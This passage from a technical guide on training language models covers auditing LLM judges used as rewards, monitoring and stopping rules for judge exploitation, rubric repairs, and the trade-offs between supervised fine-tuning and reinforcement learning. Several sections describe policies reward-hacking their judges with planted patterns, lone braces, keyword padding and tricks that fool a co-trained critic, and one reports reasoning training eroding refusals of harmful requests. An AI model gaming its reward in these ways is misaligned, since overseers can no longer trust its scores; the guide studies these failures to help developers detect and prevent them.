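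This evidence comes from only one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and patterns that the researchers planted. Without planting, the policy didn't exploit its judge within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern with a higher FPR later replaced the first, which had become so common that its rewards no longer stood out. Nobody can measure the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of, and this may be the more serious limit in rubric grading of prose, where exploits tend to be subtle.

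### Monitoring the run

The audit before training covers only the policy's early answers, and a judge's FPR can rise as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite figures that imply that one judge, working without reference answers, had an FPR of 0.32 on a weak model's answers and 0.83 on a strong model's.

The main check during training is to have a stronger judge from another company regularly score the same held-out answers as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 steps while training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per token. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept climbing to 72%. The warning sign is that the reference judge's scores fall while the training judge's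 rise. The size of the gap means little, because one judge may be stricter.

The check can be more direct when some prompts have a known answer that the judge can't see. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the reward with the truth on 25,600 of the policy's answers per run and found that the judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the opposite pattern on grade-school math, where judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Hotel replies have no answer key, but a program can check whether a reply contains a phone number, which gives a result to compare with the judge's.

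During training, people need to review two sets of answers. The first is a random sample, labeled the same way as before training, which gives new estimates of the TPR and FPR. The second is the highest-scoring rollouts, where exploits are most likely to appear. These can't be used to estimate error rates, but reading 50 of them alongside 50 from the start of training is a good way to notice a new pattern in the model's answers.

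The random sample has to be large enough to detect a change. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rightly audited its judge on answers from steps 20 to 200 and found 89.3% agreement with human labels. But it used only ten answers per checkpoint, or about 66 criteria, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline in agreement. A full re-audit is worthwhile at planned intervals, after any change to the judge, rubric or prompts, and whenever the reward or answer length jumps.

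### Deciding in advance when to stop

Since the training reward is no guide to when to stop, the team needs a rule written beforehand. One for the hotel policy might read:

- Every 25 steps, the reference judge scores replies to the same 1,000 held-out complaints.
- Training stops if that score is at least 2 points below its best at two evaluations in a row.
- Training also stops if the share of replies showing a known exploit has risen by 5 points at two evaluations in a row, which is how Lyu and colleagues define exploitation.
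- Training pauses if new expert labels put the FPR of any criterion above its limit.
- The team keeps the checkpoint with the best reference score and confirms it on new complaints, since the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

The number of held-out prompts determines how small a decline the rule can catch. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2 points with 300 prompts and 1.1 with 1,000. Using the same prompts each time should lower both figures. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the reference score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, 3 points below its peak, which a team with 300 prompts could have dismissed as noise.

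Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 64%. Requiring two bad results in a row reduces them. A more rigorous option is a statistical method designed for repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines LLM verdicts with human labels on 5–15% of the items and gives intervals that stay valid no matter how often someone checks them. In its tests, the intervals stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items.

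When experts or a reference panel can't keep up with training, the self-internalization gap described earlier can suggest when to check the judge more closely, but it can't replace their review.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

The safest repairs are simple ones, such as splitting a compound criterion, adding a reference answer or moving a check from the judge to a program. Several newer methods may improve the judge more, but the evidence for them varies.

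**Blocking known exploits.** A program can reject a known exploit, such as a lone brace, before it reaches the judge. This is worth doing but gains little time. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated before, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps because a different pattern replaced it. Training the judge to reject the exploits works better. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it reduced average false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that false acceptances had caused. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

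**Rubric Dropout**, a method from Yang and colleagues, removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. It scores all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps them comparable, and it needs no extra judge calls. Removing half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

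Dropout did not stop the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. The runs without dropout peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them near their peaks would have given better models than letting the dropout runs continue. Dropout is therefore more useful alongside a stopping rule than in place of one. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, though each condition had only one run. The method keeps at least three criteria, so it could remove only one from the four-item hotel rubric.

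**Judge ensembles.** Averaging two judges' scores can produce a worse policy than using the better judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. The trained policy scored 0.296 on HealthBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two.

The RaRE method adds two steps. It gives more weight to judges that are confident in their ratings, and when judges disagree strongly about a rollout, it sets that rollout's reward to the group's mean so that its advantage is zero. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, RaRE reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another company regraded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the gain from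 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant.

The method is also sensitive to what counts as strong disagreement. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring the 5% of rollouts with the most disagreement raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a small change seems unlikely to do so much damage, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. An ensemble also can't detect an exploit that fools both judges, because it produces no disagreement.

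**Attacking the rubric first.** *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method in which one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In the hotel task, the first model might write an answer that offers a refund with impossible conditions attached, and the third would add a criterion that the refund be unconditional.

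The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing the bad answer in full, accuracy was 71.7%, so asking a model to criticize its own rubric is a weak substitute. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the study didn't track a reference score during training, so its evidence about reward hacking is indirect. Language models also decided both what counted as a fault and which trained policy was better.

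**Impossible tasks.** Some requests can't be answered honestly in the way the user wants, and a good rubric must reward saying so. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 such requests, each with a record of the claims its evidence allows. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the provided documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An attacking model used that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply scored 36.

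They tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 of these tasks. The attacker beat or matched the honest answer with a false one on 8–26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On a harder set of 45, it never succeeded against rubrics written from the record of allowed claims. Telling models to reward faithfulness to the evidence made the attacker succeed less often, but it still succeeded on 22–49% of the harder set. These rates are uncertain, because changing only the model that checked for false claims moved one result from 33% to 76%.

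Qin and colleagues tested rubrics this way but did not train a policy on them. The test is still easy to copy. For example, a hotel guest could ask when the building work will end, which the hotel doesn't know, and a good rubric would penalize any reply that invents a date. The test also needs similar questions that do have answers, or it will favor rubrics that reward refusing.

### Minimum conditions for using a judge as the reward

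No study has tested a complete set of thresholds, so the conditions below are a cautious working standard. The FPR limit depends on the pass rate. For correct answers to outnumber wrong ones among those the judge accepts, the FPR has to stay below

pass rate × TPR / (1 − pass rate)

With a TPR of 0.9, the limit on the false positive rate is 10% when the pass rate is 10%, and 1.8% when the pass rate is 2%. This limit is stricter than requiring a positive Youden's index, which is enough only when errors are random. For a rubric, the pass rate is the share of answers that meet the criterion.

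| Condition | If it isn't met |
|---|---|
| Experts with the same context agree on each criterion | Clarify the criterion or the prompt; if they still disagree, leave it out of the reward |
| The judge agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with each other | Use a stronger judge or give it a reference answer |
| The 95% upper bound on each FPR is below the limit | Split the criterion, check it with a program or remove it |
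| The judge accepts good answers more often than any probe, and no probe would earn more than about 200 rewards over the run | Repair the judge or block the pattern, then repeat the probes |
| The rubric gives low scores to deliberately bad answers and to invented answers to impossible tasks | Revise the rubric and attack it again |
| An independent reference judge and expert time are available throughout the run | Shorten the run to what they can cover |
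| The stopping rule has numbers in it and someone has the authority to apply it | Don't start the run |

If the repairs don't work, the judge shouldn't supply the reward. It can still sort the policy's answers so that experts read the most promising ones first. The experts can then correct the best of them for use as demonstrations.

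## When to train on demonstrations instead

Four conditions favor supervised fine-tuning (SFT) over training on a reward: no grader passes its audit, the policy almost never succeeds, good examples cost less than a good grader, or the aim is a particular format, tone or procedure. One of these is often reason enough to choose SFT.

OpenAI arrived at a similar list by selling reinforcement learning as a service, with customers supplying the prompts and the grader. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method is a poor fit for a task if independent experts with the same information reach different answers, if the model always gets the lowest score or always gets the highest, or if a lucky guess can earn the reward. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds that the method is the wrong choice if no available grader, including an LLM judge, can score the answers.

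OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company is phasing out the service. It closed to organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else on January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because it worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own version in April, but with the same model. The advice remains useful because it follows from how reinforcement learning works.

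### No grader is good enough, or a good one costs too much

Suppose the judge for the hotel replies still accepts half of the replies that blame the guest, even after every repair. Reinforcement learning would train the policy to write more replies of that kind. SFT on 200 replies by an experienced manager doesn't use the judge, so the policy can't learn the judge's flaw.

If the audit failed because the experts disagreed with each other, though, their demonstrations will disagree too. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the example of people who agree on only 70% of the snippets to extract from a text, and says a model trained on their work probably won't do better than that. As with a reward, the first remedy is to clarify the task until the experts agree. If they differ only in taste, the developer can collect demonstrations in just one expert's style.

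Demonstrations can also be the better choice when a good grader is too expensive. If a manager earning $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to write each reply, 50 replies cost $750. At the rate *LexRubric* paid its experts, two people labeling the 650 replies in the earlier audit example would cost $1,950, and the training run would need more labels. Demonstrations lose this cost advantage when the task covers many different situations, because each situation needs its own examples, while one grader may cover them all.

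Barber and Denain also heard that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. That difficulty is a fair reason for a small team to start with SFT, but it isn't evidence that SFT produces a better model.

### The policy almost never succeeds

If the policy succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is

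1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Larger groups don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed per success. At a pass rate of 2%, one group of 64 and eight groups of eight have the same 73% chance of containing at least one success. The larger group only makes it more likely that a particular prompt will give the policy a useful training signal. Raising the pass rate from 2% to 10% helps more, because it nearly quadruples the share of useful groups of eight without any extra rollouts.

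If a model's pass rate is zero, increasing the group size doesn't help, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning can't improve a model from a 0% pass rate.

A measured pass rate of zero is less conclusive. A policy with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts and an 8% chance of failing all of 128, so it is worth sampling more rollouts before paying anyone to write demonstrations. A few tasks at zero may not matter if the policy succeeds on related ones. One person told Barber and Denain that a good collection might mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% can become learnable after some training on the others.

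### Demonstrations before a reward

A first stage of SFT can raise a policy's pass rate above zero, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. Suppose a coding policy never passes a test because it never calls the file editor in the right format. If a developer trains it on demonstrations of correct calls and its pass rate rises to 5%, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one success 34% of the time, and a group of 64 will contain one 96% of the time. Jiang and colleagues describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the usual order when developers combine the two.

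Training on demonstrations first isn't always necessary. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from rewards alone, but it started at 15.6% on competition mathematics, far above the 2–3% that practitioners ask for.

Reinforcement learning can amplify anything the demonstrations introduce, including bad habits. It amplified the exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted and the rare cheating in Gupta and Joshi's worked examples. Demonstrations used as a first stage before reinforcement learning therefore need to be checked for shortcuts, even rare ones.

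Too much SFT can also make the model's attempts too similar. OpenAI recommends one or two fewer passes through the data if outputs become less varied than expected. Variety matters more when reinforcement learning comes next, since eight nearly identical attempts tend to get the same score. A practical way to choose an SFT checkpoint is to sample a few groups of attempts from each one on new prompts and pick the checkpoint with the most groups that contain both successes and failures.

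Some methods mix the two kinds of training more finely. Jiang and colleagues describe one that gives the policy the opening of a demonstration and has it write the rest. The SFT loss applies to the opening and the reward to the continuation. Another method switches between the two kinds of training depending on how well the policy is doing, and a third uses SFT only on the hardest questions. All three are meant to use demonstrations where the policy can't yet succeed without help.

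### Turning rollouts into demonstrations

If the policy already solves a task sometimes, nobody has to write demonstrations for it. The developer can sample many rollouts, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on those with SFT. Researchers call this rejection fine-tuning. Barber and Denain report that labs reuse successful rollouts from reinforcement learning this way during a stage between pretraining and post-training.

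The grader's errors still matter. In the earlier example with a pass rate of 2%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the grader accepted 18 correct and 98 wrong answers out of 1,000. A policy that learned to reproduce this set exactly would be right 18 times in 116, or 16% of the time. In general, each round changes the odds of success like this:

odds after = odds before × TPR / FPR

Here each round multiplies the odds by nine, so a second round would bring the pass rate to 62% and a third to 94%. Real training won't reproduce the set exactly, and the formula assumes that the grader's errors are random. The set's advantage over a live reward is that it doesn't change during training, so an expert can read all 116 answers first and throw out the 98 wrong ones.

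The rollouts can also come from a stronger model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes prompting a larger model until it performs well, keeping the outputs that meet the developer's criteria, and training a smaller model on them. With either source, an answer can be right by luck, so tasks with only a few possible answers need a check on the reasoning too.

### Format, tone and procedure

Demonstrations efficiently teach a model how an answer should look. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 math problems with short, tidy solutions. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 64.2% to 71.7%, and a reward model's average rating of its open-ended answers rose from 0.53 to 2.11. On the 2024 AIME competition, its score rose only from 14.7% to 17.0%. The examples taught presentation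 much better than problem solving, although the reward model may simply score tidy answers higher.

SFT also suits procedures that are fairly fixed. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was increasingly used to train models to alternate between reasoning and calling tools. But Verma's search agent learned from demonstrations only how to write a query, and not when to search again. Rewarding the right final answer teaches that kind of decision more directly.

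### The claim that SFT memorizes

Many people in the field believe that SFT teaches a model to repeat its examples while reinforcement learning teaches skills that transfer. The slogan for this view, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, which compared the two methods on synthetic tasks. Huan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for mathematics later that year.

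Ren and colleagues suspected that much of the result came from how these experiments were run. By their account, Chu's models had no long written reasoning to learn from, and Huan's trained only briefly. They first repeated the brief training, giving a 14-billion-parameter model one pass through 20,480 math problems with reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model. A program had checked every final answer. As in the earlier work, the trained model improved greatly at math but little or not at all at most other things.

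When training continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. A developer who had stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer. Repetition helped more than new material. With the same number and size of updates, eight passes through about 2,560 examples gave 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass through the full set. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

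The quality and kind of examples made a large difference too:

| Examples used to train the 14-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Coding | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Human solutions to the math problems, often with missing steps | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A model's complete solutions, without its reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same solutions with the reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
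| An arithmetic game, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The last row is the best evidence against pure memorization. In the game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which requires no knowledge of science or programming. The model seems to have learned to try an approach, check it and backtrack, and to have applied these methods to other tasks.

This required a capable model. When Ren and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same math examples, it gained little or got worse on every test. The larger models' answers grew much longer early in training and shortened as their scores recovered, but the small model's answers stayed long. Answers that stay long are therefore a sign that training is unfinished or that the model is only copying the appearance of reasoning.

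Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of compute. Also, only the SFT run used worked answers from a larger model.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO in one of five simulated environments, such as a web shop or a household, and tested them in the others. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained in the household gained 65 points there. Averaged over all five training environments, agents of that size gained only 3.4 points in environments they hadn't trained in. Training in a grid world that listed the allowed actions at every step lowered the agent's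 shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3, apparently because it had come to depend on the list. Xi and colleagues didn't test SFT, so we can't tell from their results which method transfers better.

The slogan is therefore a poor reason to rule out SFT. But Ren and colleagues found good transfer when they trained a capable model repeatedly on thousands of checked examples with full reasoning. A team with 50 hotel replies should expect its model to write better hotel replies and to improve little on other tasks.

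### What the model may forget

SFT can damage skills that the examples don't use. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight specialized in math, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. General abilities fell by 33.2 points on average, while the specialized ones improved:

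| Models | Specialized skill | Before → after | General skill | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | AIME 2024 | 11.3% → 56.0% | Following instructions | 71.3% → 52.7% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | 20.1% → 55.5% | Following instructions | 75.0% → 45.1% |
| Nutrition | Average error on meals (lower is better) | 35.3 → 16.4 | Recognizing that a request isn't about food | 98.8% → 22.6% |

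After training, a nutrition model had learned the output format so well that it applied it to everything, and would answer "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. The nutrition models lower the average considerably, and without them the loss is about 24 points.

In Ren and colleagues' main run, by contrast, instruction following improved slightly. Their model had only been pretrained, whereas at least some of Tang and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions and so had more of that ability to lose. A developer who starts from a finished chat model also risks losing some of it.

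Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on demonstrations. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in the web shop and then in a crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, though longer sequences of environments sometimes caused more forgetting. Ren and colleagues cite research that links reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the policy's own text. If that is right, demonstrations filtered from the policy's own rollouts should also cause less forgetting than demonstrations by people or other models.

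Common remedies during training are to mix in examples of the old skills and to limit how far the weights can move. Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, then the original model reads that answer and writes the final one. For nutrition, this restored recognition of non-food requests to 98.0% and raised the average error only from 16.4 to 18.4. However, each request has to go through both models.

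Training on demonstrations can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the examples are unrelated to them. Ren and colleagues found that models trained on math with long reasoning became much more likely to comply with such requests. Phrases in which the model talks itself into helping, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% before training. They suspect that the model had learned to persist past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. The evaluation of any model trained on long reasoning should therefore include harmful requests, whatever the subject of the training.

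### Checking a set of demonstrations

The developer first needs to establish who wrote the demonstrations. Human-written ones can be poor, as the incomplete human solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment showed. Contractors may also hand in a language model's work as their own, a problem that a researcher raised with Barber and Denain. If the developer records the author, the date and any model used for each demonstration, they can trace a fault to its source and remove everything from that source.

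The next step is to check the demonstrations. A program can check final answers or run code, but a second expert needs to check prose. That expert should see only what the policy will see. If the manager's replies give a phone number that isn't in the prompt, the policy may learn to invent phone numbers. OpenAI warns about this kind of gap, and about examples in which the assistant promises something it can't do, such as scheduling a meeting. Length also needs checking, because OpenAI's software cut the end off examples that were too long, which could teach the policy to stop partway through a reply.

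The mix of examples should resemble real use. In OpenAI's example, if 60% of the training answers decline to help but only 5% of answers in real use should, the model will decline far too often. The hotel set also needs complaints that don't earn a refund, complaints in other languages, and some messages that aren't complaints at all. Otherwise, the model may apologize to a guest who only asks about breakfast. When the demonstrations come from filtered rollouts, keeping just a few per prompt stops the easiest prompts from dominating the training set.

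The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the model has to learn. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 carefully made examples and rethinking the task or the prompt if they make no difference. Jiang and colleagues cite a model that became a competitive general assistant after training on 1,000 varied, high-quality examples. Reasoning seems to take more, since Ren and colleagues used thousands.

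To find out whether more demonstrations would help, the developer can train once on half the set and once on all of it, then compare the results. Suppose experts approve 62% of replies after training on 100 examples and 70% after training on 200. OpenAI expects a similar gain from each doubling, so approval should reach about 78% with 400 examples. The next 8 points would take another 400 examples, which may cost more than they are worth.

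### SFT still needs grading

SFT still requires grading, because someone has to decide which examples are good and whether the trained model is better. A falling loss doesn't show that the model is better, since it only measures resemblance to the examples. OpenAI tells developers to set up an evaluation before any fine-tuning and to hold back part of the data for it.

SFT needs far fewer verdicts than RL, so experts can grade a few hundred demonstrations and a few hundred test answers. The policy also never trains against those verdicts, so it doesn't learn to exploit their errors. This makes a mediocre judge less dangerous, but if it picks the best of 64 rollouts for each prompt, it will tend to pick answers that it overrates, so experts should read the ones it picks.

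To evaluate the final hotel model, a manager could compare its replies to 200 new complaints with those of the model before training, picking the better reply without knowing which model wrote it. The win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so 55% wouldn't show an improvement. The evaluation should also include ordinary requests unrelated to hotels, because training could improve the replies to complaints while making other skills worse.

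## Getting a reward from expert answers

Some tasks come with thousands of good answers but no grader that anyone trusts. A hotel chain, for example, may have years of managers' replies to complaints. Instead of using those replies for SFT, several newer methods compute a reward from them, so the policy learns from its own attempts and has to find its own reasoning. Papers often present these methods as working without a verifier, but in each one something else does the grader's job:

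| Method | What produces the reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| RARO and similar methods | A critic trained to tell expert answers from the policy's | Many expert answers |
| Answer-probability rewards | The probability the policy gives the expert's answer after its own reasoning | Short expert answers |
| RLVRR | Keyword and style checks derived from reference answers | Reference answers and a model to write the checks |
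| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's probability for each token the policy writes | A stronger model whose token probabilities the developer can read |

### A critic that looks for the expert

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced RARO, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behavior. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. A critic then reads the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, without the policy's reasoning, and either picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or calls a tie. On the math tasks, the rewards were:

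| Critic's verdict | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the policy's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Picks the expert's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that guessed would average 0.5, so it does best by calling a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without the tie option, it would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward partly random.

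The same language model acts as both policy and critic, and each training step updates it on both roles. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of the policy's past answers. Without this store, the critic forgets how to detect the policy's old tricks, and the policy starts using them again.

In theory, RARO has the same goal as SFT, which is to make the expert's answers as probable as possible. The difficulty is that many lines of reasoning can lead to one answer, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them. Cai and colleagues therefore learn a reward r for which the best policy is

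π*(a | q) ∝ π₀(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β)

where q is the question, a is the answer, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty for drifting from it. Training raises r on expert answers and lowers it on the policy's answers. This derivation covers a critic that reads one answer at a time. The pairwise comparison is a practical addition that made training more stable.

They tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), on general math problems from the DeepMath collection, and on poetry, where GPT-5 compared the policy's poems with published ones:

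| Task and policy size | Untrained | SFT | Answer-probability reward | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

RARO beat the best alternative that doesn't use a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. Training on a verifier's verdicts still worked better than RARO where a verifier existed.

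The DeepMath comparison is unfair to SFT. Cai and colleagues discarded the problems' worked solutions, so SFT could only teach the model to state a final answer without reasoning. Written reasoning improved SFT so much in Ren and colleagues' experiments that a developer who has worked solutions should expect RARO to have a much smaller advantage, or none. The critic's job is also easier in math than on open-ended tasks. When the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic can't tell them apart, so it partly acts as an answer checker.

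The poetry result comes from GPT-5's judgments alone, with no human readers. The critic is also a language model, and the two may favor the same poems. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to get high scores from one judge and then scored well with GPT-4.1 too, which is a reason to want human readers before believing the 25%.

### Fooling the critic

The policy can still fool a critic that trains alongside it. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers, the policy cycled through ways of fooling the critic until the critic labeled everything a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% for full RARO and 35.7% for SFT. Stopping the critic from reasoning before its verdict lowered accuracy almost as much. Even with every safeguard, the rewards on poetry swung up and down during training.

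A critic can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the hotel manager signs every reply "Maria", the critic can identify the manager's replies by the signature, and the policy first learns to sign as Maria. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by changing the critic's examples. They count the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer, and they add expert reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples. Their method beat SFT in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, but only after they picked the best of three versions for each. On grade-school math, one model scored 85.8% when the critic graded only the end of the reasoning and 38.4% when it graded every token, compared with 70.1% for SFT. Comparing final answers is a simple form of verification,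 so this method suits tasks that already have a reference answer.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, are more optimistic. Their method, RAL, uses a separate critic that reads one answer at a time, and the reward is the probability it assigns to that answer being a reference. They argue that once the policy has copied the references' superficial features, those features no longer help the critic, which then has to rely on deeper ones. On multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, RAL matched training with a verifier, given a capable enough critic and enough training. The coding puzzle required a 32-billion-parameter critic and more than 4,000 steps. RAL also trained for longer than the methods it was compared with, so the results don't show that it is equally efficient.

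Bou and colleagues then trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants given only the titles. Human scientists had more trouble telling this model's abstracts from real ones than they did with abstracts from leading general-purpose models. That is better evidence than an LLM judge's score, but it only measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, and an abstract can look authentic even if the research it proposes wouldn't work.

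Rewarding resemblance to the expert also limits how good the policy can get. If the policy wrote better replies than the manager, a critic trained to pick out the manager's replies could learn to recognize the better ones as the policy's and give them a low reward. This matters little while the policy is far worse than the expert, as it was in poetry, where a policy as good as the published poets would win about half the time.

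A developer can keep the critic from learning arbitrary cues by letting it use only named properties of the answer, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) does. The developer can then inspect the reward and see whether it depends on, say, length.

### How probable the expert's answer becomes

A simpler approach needs no critic. The policy writes its reasoning, then the software inserts the expert's answer and uses the probability the policy assigns to it as the reward. If the expert's answer is "3 hours" and the policy gives it a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows that when the right answer can take only one form, this method has the same goal as sampling an answer and checking it, but with less random noise. When several forms are correct, it has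 the same weakness as exact matching, because reasoning that leads to "180 minutes" gets a low reward.

Long answers cause a different problem, because the probability of the whole answer is close to zero. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the reward is about 10⁻³⁰. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.55 increases the reward to about 10⁻²⁶, which is still too small for the policy to learn from. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward avoids this, because the two rewards become −69 and −60. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual tokens.

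*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On math problems with short answers, both the probability and its logarithm did slightly better than a right-or-wrong check when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled at random, the logarithm did much worse than the check (44.2% against 55.4% for one model).

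On long proofs and general requests, the plain probability taught the models almost nothing useful. The logarithm only matched SFT, because the models nearly stopped reasoning. On proofs, one model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5. The gradient for one line of reasoning z and expert answer a* helps explain why the result resembled SFT:

log π(a* | q, z) × ∇ log π(z | q) + ∇ log π(a* | q, z)

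The first term reinforces useful reasoning, and the second is ordinary SFT on the answer. Once the reasoning has almost disappeared, only the second term matters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that the reasoning shrank because shorter reasoning made the reference answer more probable at the start of training. Forcing the models to keep reasoning made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that another team beat SFT on long answers, with about ten times as much training.

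### Turning reference answers into checks

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVRR, which uses a language model to prepare the reward before training, so that no judge is needed during training. The model lists the key points of each reference answer and picks a few keywords for each point. It also writes small Python programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score, based on the keywords, and a style score, based on the programs.

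For each key point, the content score is

length of the longest keyword sequence shared in order / number of keywords in the longer list

Suppose the reference reply has the keywords "refund" and "second night". A reply that uses each once, in that order, scores 2/2. If it repeats "refund" twice more at the end, it scores 2/4. When the researchers dropped this penalty and only counted which keywords appeared, the policy padded its answers to include more of them, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

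Those benchmarks test general requests. The other results for the same 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 |
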